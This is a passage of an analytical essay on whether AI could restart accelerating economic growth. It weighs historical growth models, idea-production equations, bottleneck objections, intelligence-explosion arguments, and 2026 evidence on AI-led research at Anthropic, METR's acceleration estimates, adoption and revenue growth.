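Christiano also addressed Britain, arguing that a small region can grow much faster than the rest of the world for a long time without changing the world total much. When the region becomes a large share of the total, world growth seems to jump, even though nothing sudden has happened there. He thought it was chance that Europe industrialised before China, and that China might have followed within a few centuries anyway. Garfinkel replied that almost all economic historians think China was nowhere near an industrial revolution.

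Roodman's reply was mostly about method. He thought Garfinkel had often tested the wrong claim. Kremer's B of 1 may well be too high, but any B above zero makes growth accelerate towards infinity. Garfinkel accepted this criticism.

Second, Roodman argued that judging whether a curve fits requires specifying what kind of errors it should make. Otherwise, someone could draw the Manhattan skyline through the data and attribute every discrepancy to chance. If a model is right, its errors should be unrelated to one another, so a long run of errors in the same direction suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Kremer had checked his model's errors for this pattern, and Roodman thought Garfinkel ignored that check in his example of a world that suddenly starts growing in 1700.

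Roodman is right about the method, but his own model fails the same check because its errors are correlated (p = 0.007), as the run of surprises in the nineteenth century suggests. In the same reply, he said that growth may be best seen as episodic after all. He had started with the smooth curve partly because it was simpler, and he knew of no equally simple theory of why jumps happen.

Garfinkel is right that the data before 1500 are too poor to show a steady acceleration, but he doesn't show that there wasn't one. He favored a single break largely because of what historians say about how farming and industrial societies worked, and he admitted that he held this view only loosely.

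### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

The last century has much better data, which suggest that growth did not accelerate. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital), which Acemoglu used in his forecast. They found that it grows by a constant amount, rather than by a constant percentage as economists normally assume.

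If American productivity in 1947 counts as 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first. After 40 years productivity had doubled, so the same 0.025 was 1.25% growth, and after 60 years it was 1%. Jones and colleagues fitted two models to the years up to 1983, one in which productivity grows by a constant amount each year and one in which it grows by a constant percentage. The first predicted productivity up to 2019 well, while the second predicted far too much. On this reading, the productivity slowdown is the same yearly increase measured against a larger base.

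When the comparison was repeated for 23 countries, the constant-amount model did better in most of them. The usual model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger. The data showed no lasting acceleration in Korea, Taiwan or China either, even during the years of "miracle growth".

In the equation for output, growth by constant amounts means that B is −1, whereas Roodman's estimate is 0.55. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because output can also grow through more workers and more capital, and Roodman's estimate covers twelve thousand years. But the finding fits poorly with a simple version of the ideas loop. Between 1950 and 2019 the world's population tripled and research effort rose, yet American productivity kept rising by the same amount each year. Roodman responds to such evidence by arguing that growth can still accelerate while ideas get harder to find,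 as long as better technology also brings more capital and more people. However, falling birth rates have broken the link between better technology and more people.

American productivity can't always have grown by the same amount each year. Extending a rise of 0.025 a year back from 1947 puts it at zero in 1907. Jones and colleagues found a break around 1930, when the yearly increase more than tripled. Even the smaller increases before 1930, extended backwards, would put productivity at zero around 1840, so there must have been at least one earlier break. Their model can therefore describe long-run growth only if the yearly increase sometimes jumps. Between jumps the percentage growth rate gradually falls, and the next jump raises it again.

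### Whether growth could accelerate again

The record rules out a constant growth rate over the whole of history. Even allowing for large errors in the early figures, the economy now grows dozens of times faster than it did before 1500. But the record can't show whether the growth rate had already been rising for thousands of years before 1500. Better archaeology might eventually help, although it won't provide output statistics for periods as early as 3000 BC.

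The three readings differ less about the future than the dispute suggests. If growth has accelerated along a smooth curve, another acceleration is to be expected. If it has jumped, Garfinkel suggested asking how likely the growth rate is to jump at least once more after two earlier jumps, and thought the probability should be above 50%, though lower than the smooth curve implies. Roodman pointed out that if each of Hanson's growth modes is shorter and faster than the last, a series of jumps also tends towards infinity. Only the single-break reading gives no particular reason to expect another acceleration, and it doesn't rule one out.

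Christiano summed up his conclusion from the history as "maybe, maybe not". He considered this a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, and said it made him look at what was happening in technology. That seems the right way to use the historical record. The record gives no date, because the only model that produces one assumes that extra output still creates extra minds, which hasn't been true since birth rates fell.

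## Whether AI would restart accelerating growth

Kremer's loop between people, ideas and output broke when birth rates fell, but AI could restore it by replacing the missing people with machines. Higher output would fund more computers and robots, some of which would do research, and their discoveries would raise output further. The new loop could also run much faster, because copying a trained AI model takes far less time than raising and educating a scientist.

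Whether growth would accelerate depends mainly on how much of the work machines can do and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### An equation for new ideas

Let A be the level of technology, measured by how much a given set of workers and machines can produce, and let R be the number of researchers. In a standard model, technology has a growth rate of

c × R^p × A^(−h).

The constant c only sets the scale. The power p describes how well researchers work in parallel. If p is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If p is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The power h describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If p is 1 and h is 2, technology that is twice as good needs four times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

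With a fixed number of researchers, growth gradually slows. If their number rises by n percent a year, technology's growth rate settles at p × n / h percent. With the same values of p and h, 4% more researchers each year would produce 2% growth, and 1% more would produce 0.5%.

Now suppose that output can buy researchers. Output also depends on things nobody can manufacture, such as land and, at present, human workers. Let a be the share of production that comes from things the economy can make more of. If a is 0.9, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 10%, because the extra output buys more machines, which produce more output again. In general the figure is 1/(1 − a)%, and growth accelerates if

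p / (1 − a) > h.

The table applies this to three simplified economies, with p equal to 1 and h equal to 2.

| Economy | What extra output can add | a | p / (1 − a) | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | People | 2/3 | 3 | Yes |
| Modern | Machines that need people to run them | 1/3 | 1.5 | No |
| With AI workers | Machines that do most human work | 0.9 | 10 | Yes |

The values for h and for the AI economy are made up. One third is roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and buildings today, and two-thirds is the value in the version of Kremer's model described earlier. If machines could do everything, a would be 1, and growth would accelerate for any finite h.

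Machines could also speed up growth without any new ideas. Suppose a robot costs $50,000, does $50,000 worth of work a year and never wears out, and its owner spends half of its earnings on more robots. The number of robots then grows by 50% a year. With ordinary machines, this growth soon stops because extra machines are of little use without extra workers. Robots that could do the workers' jobs could keep multiplying until land, energy or materials ran short.

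### Davidson's report on explosive growth

Tom Davidson gave the fullest early defense of this argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He asked whether gross world product might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance that AI would drive growth of 20–30% a year by 2100. If economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of 3% a year for the rest of the century, her forecast would have to be wrong.

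Davidson found that it didn't. In most of the models they used to project growth to 2100, economists assumed that technology would improve at a constant rate. Models meant to explain the constant rate usually need a parameter to take an exact value, and a slight change in it sends growth towards zero or infinity. In the equation above, for example, a fixed number of researchers produces constant growth only if h is exactly zero.

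Davidson found one model, by the economist Pietro Peretto, that avoids the problem. In it, new firms keep appearing and spread research more thinly, which stops growth from accelerating. But the model also implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. Davidson put about 75% probability on a different explanation, that growth has been steady because the number of researchers has kept rising while ideas have become harder to find. If so, economic growth should slow as population growth slows, so he also considered long stagnation "highly plausible".

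When he changed the models of recent growth so that machines could substitute very well for human labour, most of them predicted explosive growth. The older models, in which population and ideas feed each other, gave the same result once AI systems took the place of people. His third argument, which did not rely on a model, was that the growth rate has risen greatly over ten thousand years, and 120 years of steady growth aren't enough to rule out another rise.

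The experts he could find disagreed with him. In the most recent survey of growth forecasts to 2100, every respondent was 90% sure that average growth in income per person would stay below 5% a year. But the organisers showed them data only for the twentieth century, didn't mention AI, and didn't ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. The respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

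Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He took seriously the objections that 30% growth is far outside anything on record, that some work may resist automation, and that research may bring diminishing returns. He also listed the objection that no part of the economy was showing explosive growth, which is much weaker now. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. These companies still grow by drawing money, chips and electricity from the rest of the economy, and a self-sustaining loop would eventually have to grow without doing so.

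### Software first, then factories

Later work split the loop into parts. The quickest part may be software. Daniel Eth and Davidson describe it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI). Suppose AI does all AI research and nobody builds another chip. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, where A now means the efficiency of the software, and its growth rate is proportional to

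A^(p − h).

This is the superexponential equation again, with B equal to p − h, so software progress accelerates if p is larger than h, even without a sudden breakthrough. Forethought notes that such an explosion would soon make rules based on computing power outdated, because developers could get much more capable AI from the same chips.

In a follow-up, Davidson estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

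Growth also depends on how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord finds that growth towards infinity is harder to reach than the economists' equations suggest. Suppose each generation takes six months. If every generation is twice as capable as the last, growth is only exponential. If the first generation doubles capability, the second triples it and the third quadruples it, growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite on every date. It can become infinite only if the time per generation also shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training and testing a large model take time, so this is a useful correction to the simplest curves. Even so, the second example would bring a dramatic 24-fold improvement in eighteen months.

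Better software is also not the same as higher output. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat explosions in technology and industry as further stages. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the industrial stage to begin with AI directing human workers and then move to factories where robots build more robots and factories. They argue that such factories could double in number about once a year with present-day physical technology. This growth of 100% a year would be in line with Hanson's causal reasoning but far slower than his doubling every week or two.

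In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found such growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. Their main uncertainties were regulation, physical bottlenecks, the value of superhuman abilities and the speed of automation. In 2025 Epoch released GATE, a model of the whole economy in which investment buys computing power, computing power determines what share of tasks AI can do, and automating tasks raises output, part of which is reinvested. Such models help show which assumptions matter, but modellers still have to guess some inputs, such as how much computing power it would take to automate a nurse's job.

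### The slowest step

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make the most influential objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Research consists of many tasks, and progress may depend on the ones that are hardest to speed up. Suppose a project takes 90 weeks of reading, calculating and writing code, followed by a ten-week experiment. If AI makes the first 90 weeks of work instantaneous but cannot shorten the experiment, the project takes ten weeks instead of 100. Further improvements in AI will not make it any faster.

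If AI makes a share f of the work instantaneous, the largest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − f). That is twofold for half the work, tenfold for 90% and a hundredfold for 99%. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies the same reasoning to an AI that improves its own program. If it can speed up only nine-tenths of the program's component processes, the program becomes at most ten times faster.

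Bottlenecks also affect the value of *a* in the condition for accelerating growth. When a task becomes cheap, people usually spend a smaller share of their money on it, as happened with food. So the share of production due to machines may fall below 0.9 as machines multiply, because the scarce human tasks become the expensive part. In one version of Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and growth stays steady while this continues. This fits the last two centuries fairly well, since people automated an enormous amount of work without any lasting acceleration in growth. In the same family of models, however, growth can accelerate without limit once machines do every task.

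When the price of computation halves, its share of spending rises only if people buy more than twice as much. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) says that for decades people have bought about twice as much with each halving, so information technology has remained a roughly constant share of the economy. He thinks AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave many others much as they were.

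One reply is that a tenfold speedup in technological improvement would fit seventy years of progress into seven. For many questions about AI, it hardly matters whether growth continues to accelerate after that.

A second reply is that the slow part can be shortened. A laboratory with unlimited analysis and very few experiments would choose its experiments far more carefully, run several at once and replace some with simulations. It might need four weeks of experiments instead of ten, and the project would then be 25 times faster. AI could also direct robots that run experiments all night. But some delays are very hard to shorten. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, although a good enough model of the body might one day replace it.

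The objection therefore seems strong against the claim that automating *most* research would cause explosive growth, but weak if all of it is automated. Estimating how likely the last few percent are to be automated requires knowledge of AI and robots that growth theory doesn't provide.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

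Thorstad's main example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which measured research productivity. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself, whoever is working on it. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

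This is right, but the chip example is much better for the other side than it first appears. Doubling every two years for 43 years is 21.5 doublings, or about a three-million-fold improvement. Spread over those doublings, an eighteen-fold increase in effort is only about 14% per doubling. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, each doubling would have supplied 100% more research effort when the next one needed only 14% more. Progress would have accelerated enormously, in spite of the decline that Bloom and colleagues found. (In practice it also took ever more expensive factories, which programs alone couldn't have provided.)

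The economy as a whole looks less promising. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the United States imply an h of about 3 if p is 1. Growth would then accelerate only if a were above two-thirds, so machines would have to account for far more of production than they do now. The same h would put the farming economy in the table on the borderline, which fits the doubts about whether growth accelerated before 1500.

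Growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Davidson and Roodman both include this difficulty in their models, as Thorstad notes, and their models can still produce accelerating growth. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty rises faster than the supply of researchers. Thorstad concedes that machines have one advantage. Ideas get harder to find partly because human researchers have more and more to learn before they reach the frontier, and AI is very good at holding a large stock of knowledge.

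Thorstad is also arguing against a stronger claim than Davidson's. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad reasonably asks for very strong evidence before anyone believes in such a curve. He sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he says deserve serious consideration.

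The other half of the condition, how well researchers work in parallel, gets less attention than it should. A company with a million AI researchers might find that most of them try the same things. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups of AI agents bring dramatic gains. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise expects more repetition and waste as developers put more agents and computing power into a problem, and therefore progress closer to linear than exponential. Both are arguing for a low p in the equation. If p were 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress only about eightfold.

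### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies are now the best place to test these arguments, because they have the most capable systems and the strongest reasons to use them in research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the work AI does. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, as Ian Carlos Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure was under 1% in February.

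*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method in more detail. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy. The model being measured also did the rating, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the share of work Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is too large an increase to dismiss on those grounds.

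It is weaker evidence about speed. If the 26% had become instantaneous and everything else had stayed the same, research would be 1.35 times as fast. In a note on Anthropic's chart, Narayanan argues more broadly that handing a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, that automating tasks isn't the same as automating a whole process, and that none of these guarantees faster progress. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects AI to take over every task that people can specify, leaving them the ill-defined work in between.

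According to a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, if coding was half of a researcher's work and the other half can't be sped up, useful code output can at most double. A company that reports a much larger increase has probably started writing code nobody would have bothered to write before, or has also sped up the other half.

Narayanan and his colleagues have also had AI agents do open-ended research, and found them limited in creativity and judgment, among other things. These weaknesses are in the part of research that people would still have to do, so they fit his prediction for now. But he gives them little weight because developers may soon overcome them.

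Narayanan is more concerned about what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use the same few models may end up with similar ideas. That is another reason to expect a low p in the equation. He suspects it is too early to tell whether the problem will hurt companies that rely on AI-led research.

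### Whether the loop is strong enough

AI could do a great deal of AI research without causing runaway growth, if each improvement led to a smaller one. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that this is happening now. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI research were fully autonomous. On a simple reading, a gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.1 to 0.2, then 0.01 to 0.04, and so on. These gains add up to between 1.11 and 1.25, so the feedback adds at most a quarter to whatever people and extra computing power achieve. Naam still expects very fast progress, and says that he could be wrong and that better data are badly needed.

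Later evidence has weakened one of Naam's arguments. In September he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, according to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). On November 5, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

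METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would be only about 1.2 times the old one. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Ben Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

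Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI can't have done much of the research behind that speedup, since Claude was leading under 1% of Anthropic's work almost two years later. A single doubling of the pace could therefore come from either a new method or the start of a feedback loop. A second and third doubling within a year or two, with no new method to explain them, would be much stronger evidence for the loop. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

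Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If the acceleration has come from rapidly rising company budgets, it will slow when the budgets stop rising, unless AI's own contribution to progress is large enough by then to sustain it.

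The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will restart accelerating growth. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. His main reason, in the essay that Smith quotes, is that AI research resembles mathematics. In both, a program can check many of the answers and AI can practise thousands of times. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The comparison works well for the parts of AI research that are quick to check, such as making a program run faster. It is weaker for experiments that need weeks on a large share of a company's computers, because better ideas don't give the company more computers.

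Even complete success in AI research might not carry over to the rest of the economy. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) disputes the usual assumption that superintelligence in every field would soon follow, arguing that most fields lack the practice data that coding has. If he is right, an intelligence explosion could do little to raise the value of *a* for the whole economy.

Smith is agnostic about the explosion and increasingly doubts that it is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without one. He has a strong case where economic growth is concerned. AI could come to do nearly all of the world's work through fifteen or twenty years of steady improvement, and if p/(1 − a) then exceeded h, growth would accelerate even though no single year had looked like an explosion. A sudden leap in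 software would give the world far better programs but no more factories, power stations or laboratories than it had the year before.

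## Whether AI is spreading and acting like earlier technologies

Even if AI eventually makes economic growth accelerate again, its first few years could look much like those of electricity or the internet. But the precedents lead to different expectations about some things people can already observe. If AI is like electricity, there should be heavy investment, slow change inside firms, and machines that do what their operators direct. If it fits Hanson's growth modes, a small part of the economy should be growing at an extraordinary rate. If it resembles the rise of Homo sapiens, it should be starting to do intellectual work without much help, and perhaps to act in ways nobody asked for.

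### What AI has done to the economy

The clearest economic effect so far comes from building AI, and much less from using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated on November 9 that building and equipping data centres had made American gross domestic product (GDP, the national counterpart of gross world product) about 0.3% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than it would have been without the boom. The boom began in mid-2024.

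Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. He found that spending on computers, communications equipment and data centres had risen above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that three-quarters of this went on imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. That leaves about 0.3%, and the remaining effects in his simulation roughly cancel out. The accompanying boom in share prices adds about another 0.3% by encouraging more spending, for a total of 0.6%.

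In *What If?*, Furman warns that the model tends to produce small responses, partly because economists estimated its parameters from calm periods. Even twice his estimate would be a modest effect.

Furman had earlier calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). This accounting share doesn't show how much GDP would have grown without AI. Furman guessed at the time that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other sectors make up perhaps half of the difference.

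Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI buildout will average 3.63% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than railroads, highways or telecommunications took. Spending on this scale doesn't show whether AI is an ordinary technology or an extraordinary one, because investors can spend this much on either and can be wrong about which they are buying.

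Productivity is a better test, because it depends on what people do with AI once they have it. Four Federal Reserve economists completed most of the analysis for *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) in June. They found that AI's effects on total productivity still appeared small, and that the recent pickup in American productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative AI. They called the effects on jobs small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence that AI had affected people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations.

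CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches a similar conclusion. Over the four quarters to early 2026, American output per hour grew by roughly 2.5%, but total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% once adjusted for how hard existing staff and equipment were worked. A single year of this measure is too noisy to show that AI contributes nothing, but it suggests that a productivity boom is unlikely to have arrived already. Furman is slightly more positive. He sees signs of a small gain from AI, though he calls them debatable.

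None of this contradicts the view that AI will behave like electricity, since the gains from electric motors took about forty years to appear. It doesn't contradict Hanson either, because ordinary economic statistics would give almost no warning of the kind of transition he describes. His paper works through a scenario in which the new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041. In that year it raises the economy's growth rate by 6% of its previous value, for example from 4% to 4.24%, and the year before by less than 0.4%. Yet by 2047, Hanson calculated, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

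The productivity figures count against the prediction that AI would transform the whole economy within four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they are a poor guide to the next ten years. Noah Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. By then, America was already well into a productivity boom driven by information technology.

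### How fast people have taken it up

Claims that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology depend heavily on what counts as using it. The figures below cover different groups of users, so they are mainly useful as a rough guide to the pace of adoption.

| Technology | What the figure counts | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Power used in American factories | 5% in 1900 | About half in 1920 |
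| Personal computers | American households with a computer | 8% in 1984 | 51% in 2000 |
| Internet | American households with access at home | 18% in 1997 | 50% in 2001 |
| AI in mathematics | New mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI | 4% in April 2026 | 25% in August 2026 |

The household figures come from US Census Bureau surveys, and the last row from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The mathematicians adopted AI very quickly, but they are a small and expert group, they had nothing to install, and some may have used AI earlier without saying so. Acknowledging AI also doesn't mean it contributed much. Mathematicians credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in only 6% of the August preprints.

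The table also shows that adoption was speeding up before AI. Home internet access spread much faster than the home computer, largely because it could use computers and telephone lines that people already had. AI in turn runs over the internet. Each technology has spread faster because of the ones before it, so a faster start for AI doesn't by itself make it a different kind of thing.

Firms have been much slower than individuals to take up AI. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly among both, but that most American firms were using AI only lightly or not at all. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this gap between access and intensive use.

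AI differs most clearly from earlier technologies in how fast its price has fallen. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell by about 47% a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold each year. It fell faster than the prices of the four technologies they compared it with, which were electricity, computing, lithium batteries and DNA sequencing. The rate was four times that of DNA sequencing and 18 times that of batteries.

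If cost were the main obstacle, a technology as cheap as AI should be everywhere. Most firms still use it little, which suggests that the main obstacles are unreliable results, the work of reorganising, or the lack of an obvious use. This is fairly good evidence for the slow later stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. It is weaker evidence about how long those stages will last, because the AI that firms are slow to adopt in 2026 is very different from what was available in 2024.

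### A small sector growing very fast

If a new growth mode starts as a small part of the economy, as Hanson suggests, that part should already be growing at roughly the rate the whole economy will later reach. AI is the obvious candidate, so researchers can test the idea by measuring AI's growth now, without waiting for national statistics.

| What is growing | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
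| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Revenue of the leading AI developers | About 5-fold | 5 months |

The first figure covers the period since 2024 and comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The third, from Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is for programs that carry out tasks over many steps. It exceeds the growth in raw computing power because new chips can improve much more at running models than they do in basic speed. The revenue figure comes from Li and Bye (2026), *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*.

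These rates are much faster than any national economy has grown, though still well short of the doubling every two weeks that Hanson extrapolated from the past. They are close to the estimate from his separate economic reasoning, that output would double in a year or less. The closest rate to his two-week figure is at OpenAI, where Epoch AI found that researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. A few hundred or thousand people can increase their use of a tool that fast for a while, but they soon run out of work to give it.

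A sector can grow this fast for years without much effect on the whole economy. Suppose AI is 1% of an economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. In the first year AI adds about one percentage point, and the economy grows by 3%. In the fourth year it grows by 9%. Growth does not become explosive until the seventh year, when it reaches 38%. By the end of that year AI is 128 times its original size, larger than the whole economy was at the start.

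AI revenue is still below the starting point in this example. Stewart gives annualised revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Together that is about 0.3% of American GDP, which overstates their share because some of the money goes to chipmakers and power companies and some of the customers are abroad. But fivefold annual growth would close the gap quickly. Li and Bye calculate that it would take the leading developers to roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or 3% of present American GDP. Two more years at the same pace would bring their revenue to about three-quarters of present GDP. Either revenue growth slows a great deal before 2030, or the economy changes so much that the spread of electricity is no longer a useful comparison.

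Hanson himself noted that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but that they "almost always slow down as they become limited by" the size of the whole economy. A small industry can draw workers, money and materials from all the others, but once it is large, it has already taken most of what it could get, and its growth depends on the rest of the economy producing more.

Some of these limits are already visible in AI. Carollo and colleagues report rising prices for the memory chips that data centres need, and Li and Bye identify memory as the bottleneck in making AI hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on course in June to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. Epoch AI also puts AI capital spending at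 close to $1 trillion a year worldwide. If that spending doubled every year, it would nearly equal present American GDP after five years.

Growth in computing capacity has slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say it wasn't statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips. The earlier drop followed an unusual surge after ChatGPT, so it may mean little. Still, a growth mode in Hanson's sense grows at the same rate from when it is tiny until it dominates, and AI's growth hasn't stayed at one rate for even five years.

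Demand is another possible limit. Li and Bye estimate that the AI hardware produced through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. If a fifth of that computing power earned money at current prices, revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, several times what the fivefold trend implies. But prices are falling by almost half each quarter, so customers would have to buy far more than the estimate assumes to generate that much revenue. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a lack of demand was not yet the problem.

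Hanson's own example from 2000 shows how easily the test can mislead. He found it suggestive that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades. The doubling continued for many more years, but the world economy never began to follow it. Quiggin pointed out that falling prices kept information technology's share of the economy roughly constant. Revenue is therefore a better sign of a new growth mode than chips or agents. AI passes Hanson's test so far, but computers passed an easier version of it and turned out to be an ordinary technology.

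### Instrument or agent

Unlike steam engines, AI systems increasingly help decide how work gets done, at least in fields where someone can check the result. Williams cites measurements of the longest software tasks that leading AI systems can complete half the time, with length measured by the hours a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024, which amounts to 8- to 16-fold growth a year.

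The most striking examples come from mathematics. The first Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 2026 was Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Ben Linford (2026) recounts in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that in November a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. It had the proof by the third day of its run. The result limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on most inputs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later that month, and others have since verified it.

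Few forecasters predicted this. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025, and little more than a year later it was settling questions that professional mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. Williams contrasts the superforecasters with Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027* and whose 2021 scenario of AI progress up to 2026 has proved surprisingly accurate.

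The proofs are hard to reconcile with the view that AI will only modestly outperform trained people at most intellectual work. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that mathematics has turned out to be an exception, like chess, and that their explicit predictions were about forecasting world events and persuading people, which proofs can't test. But this answer adds a very large field to the list of exceptions.

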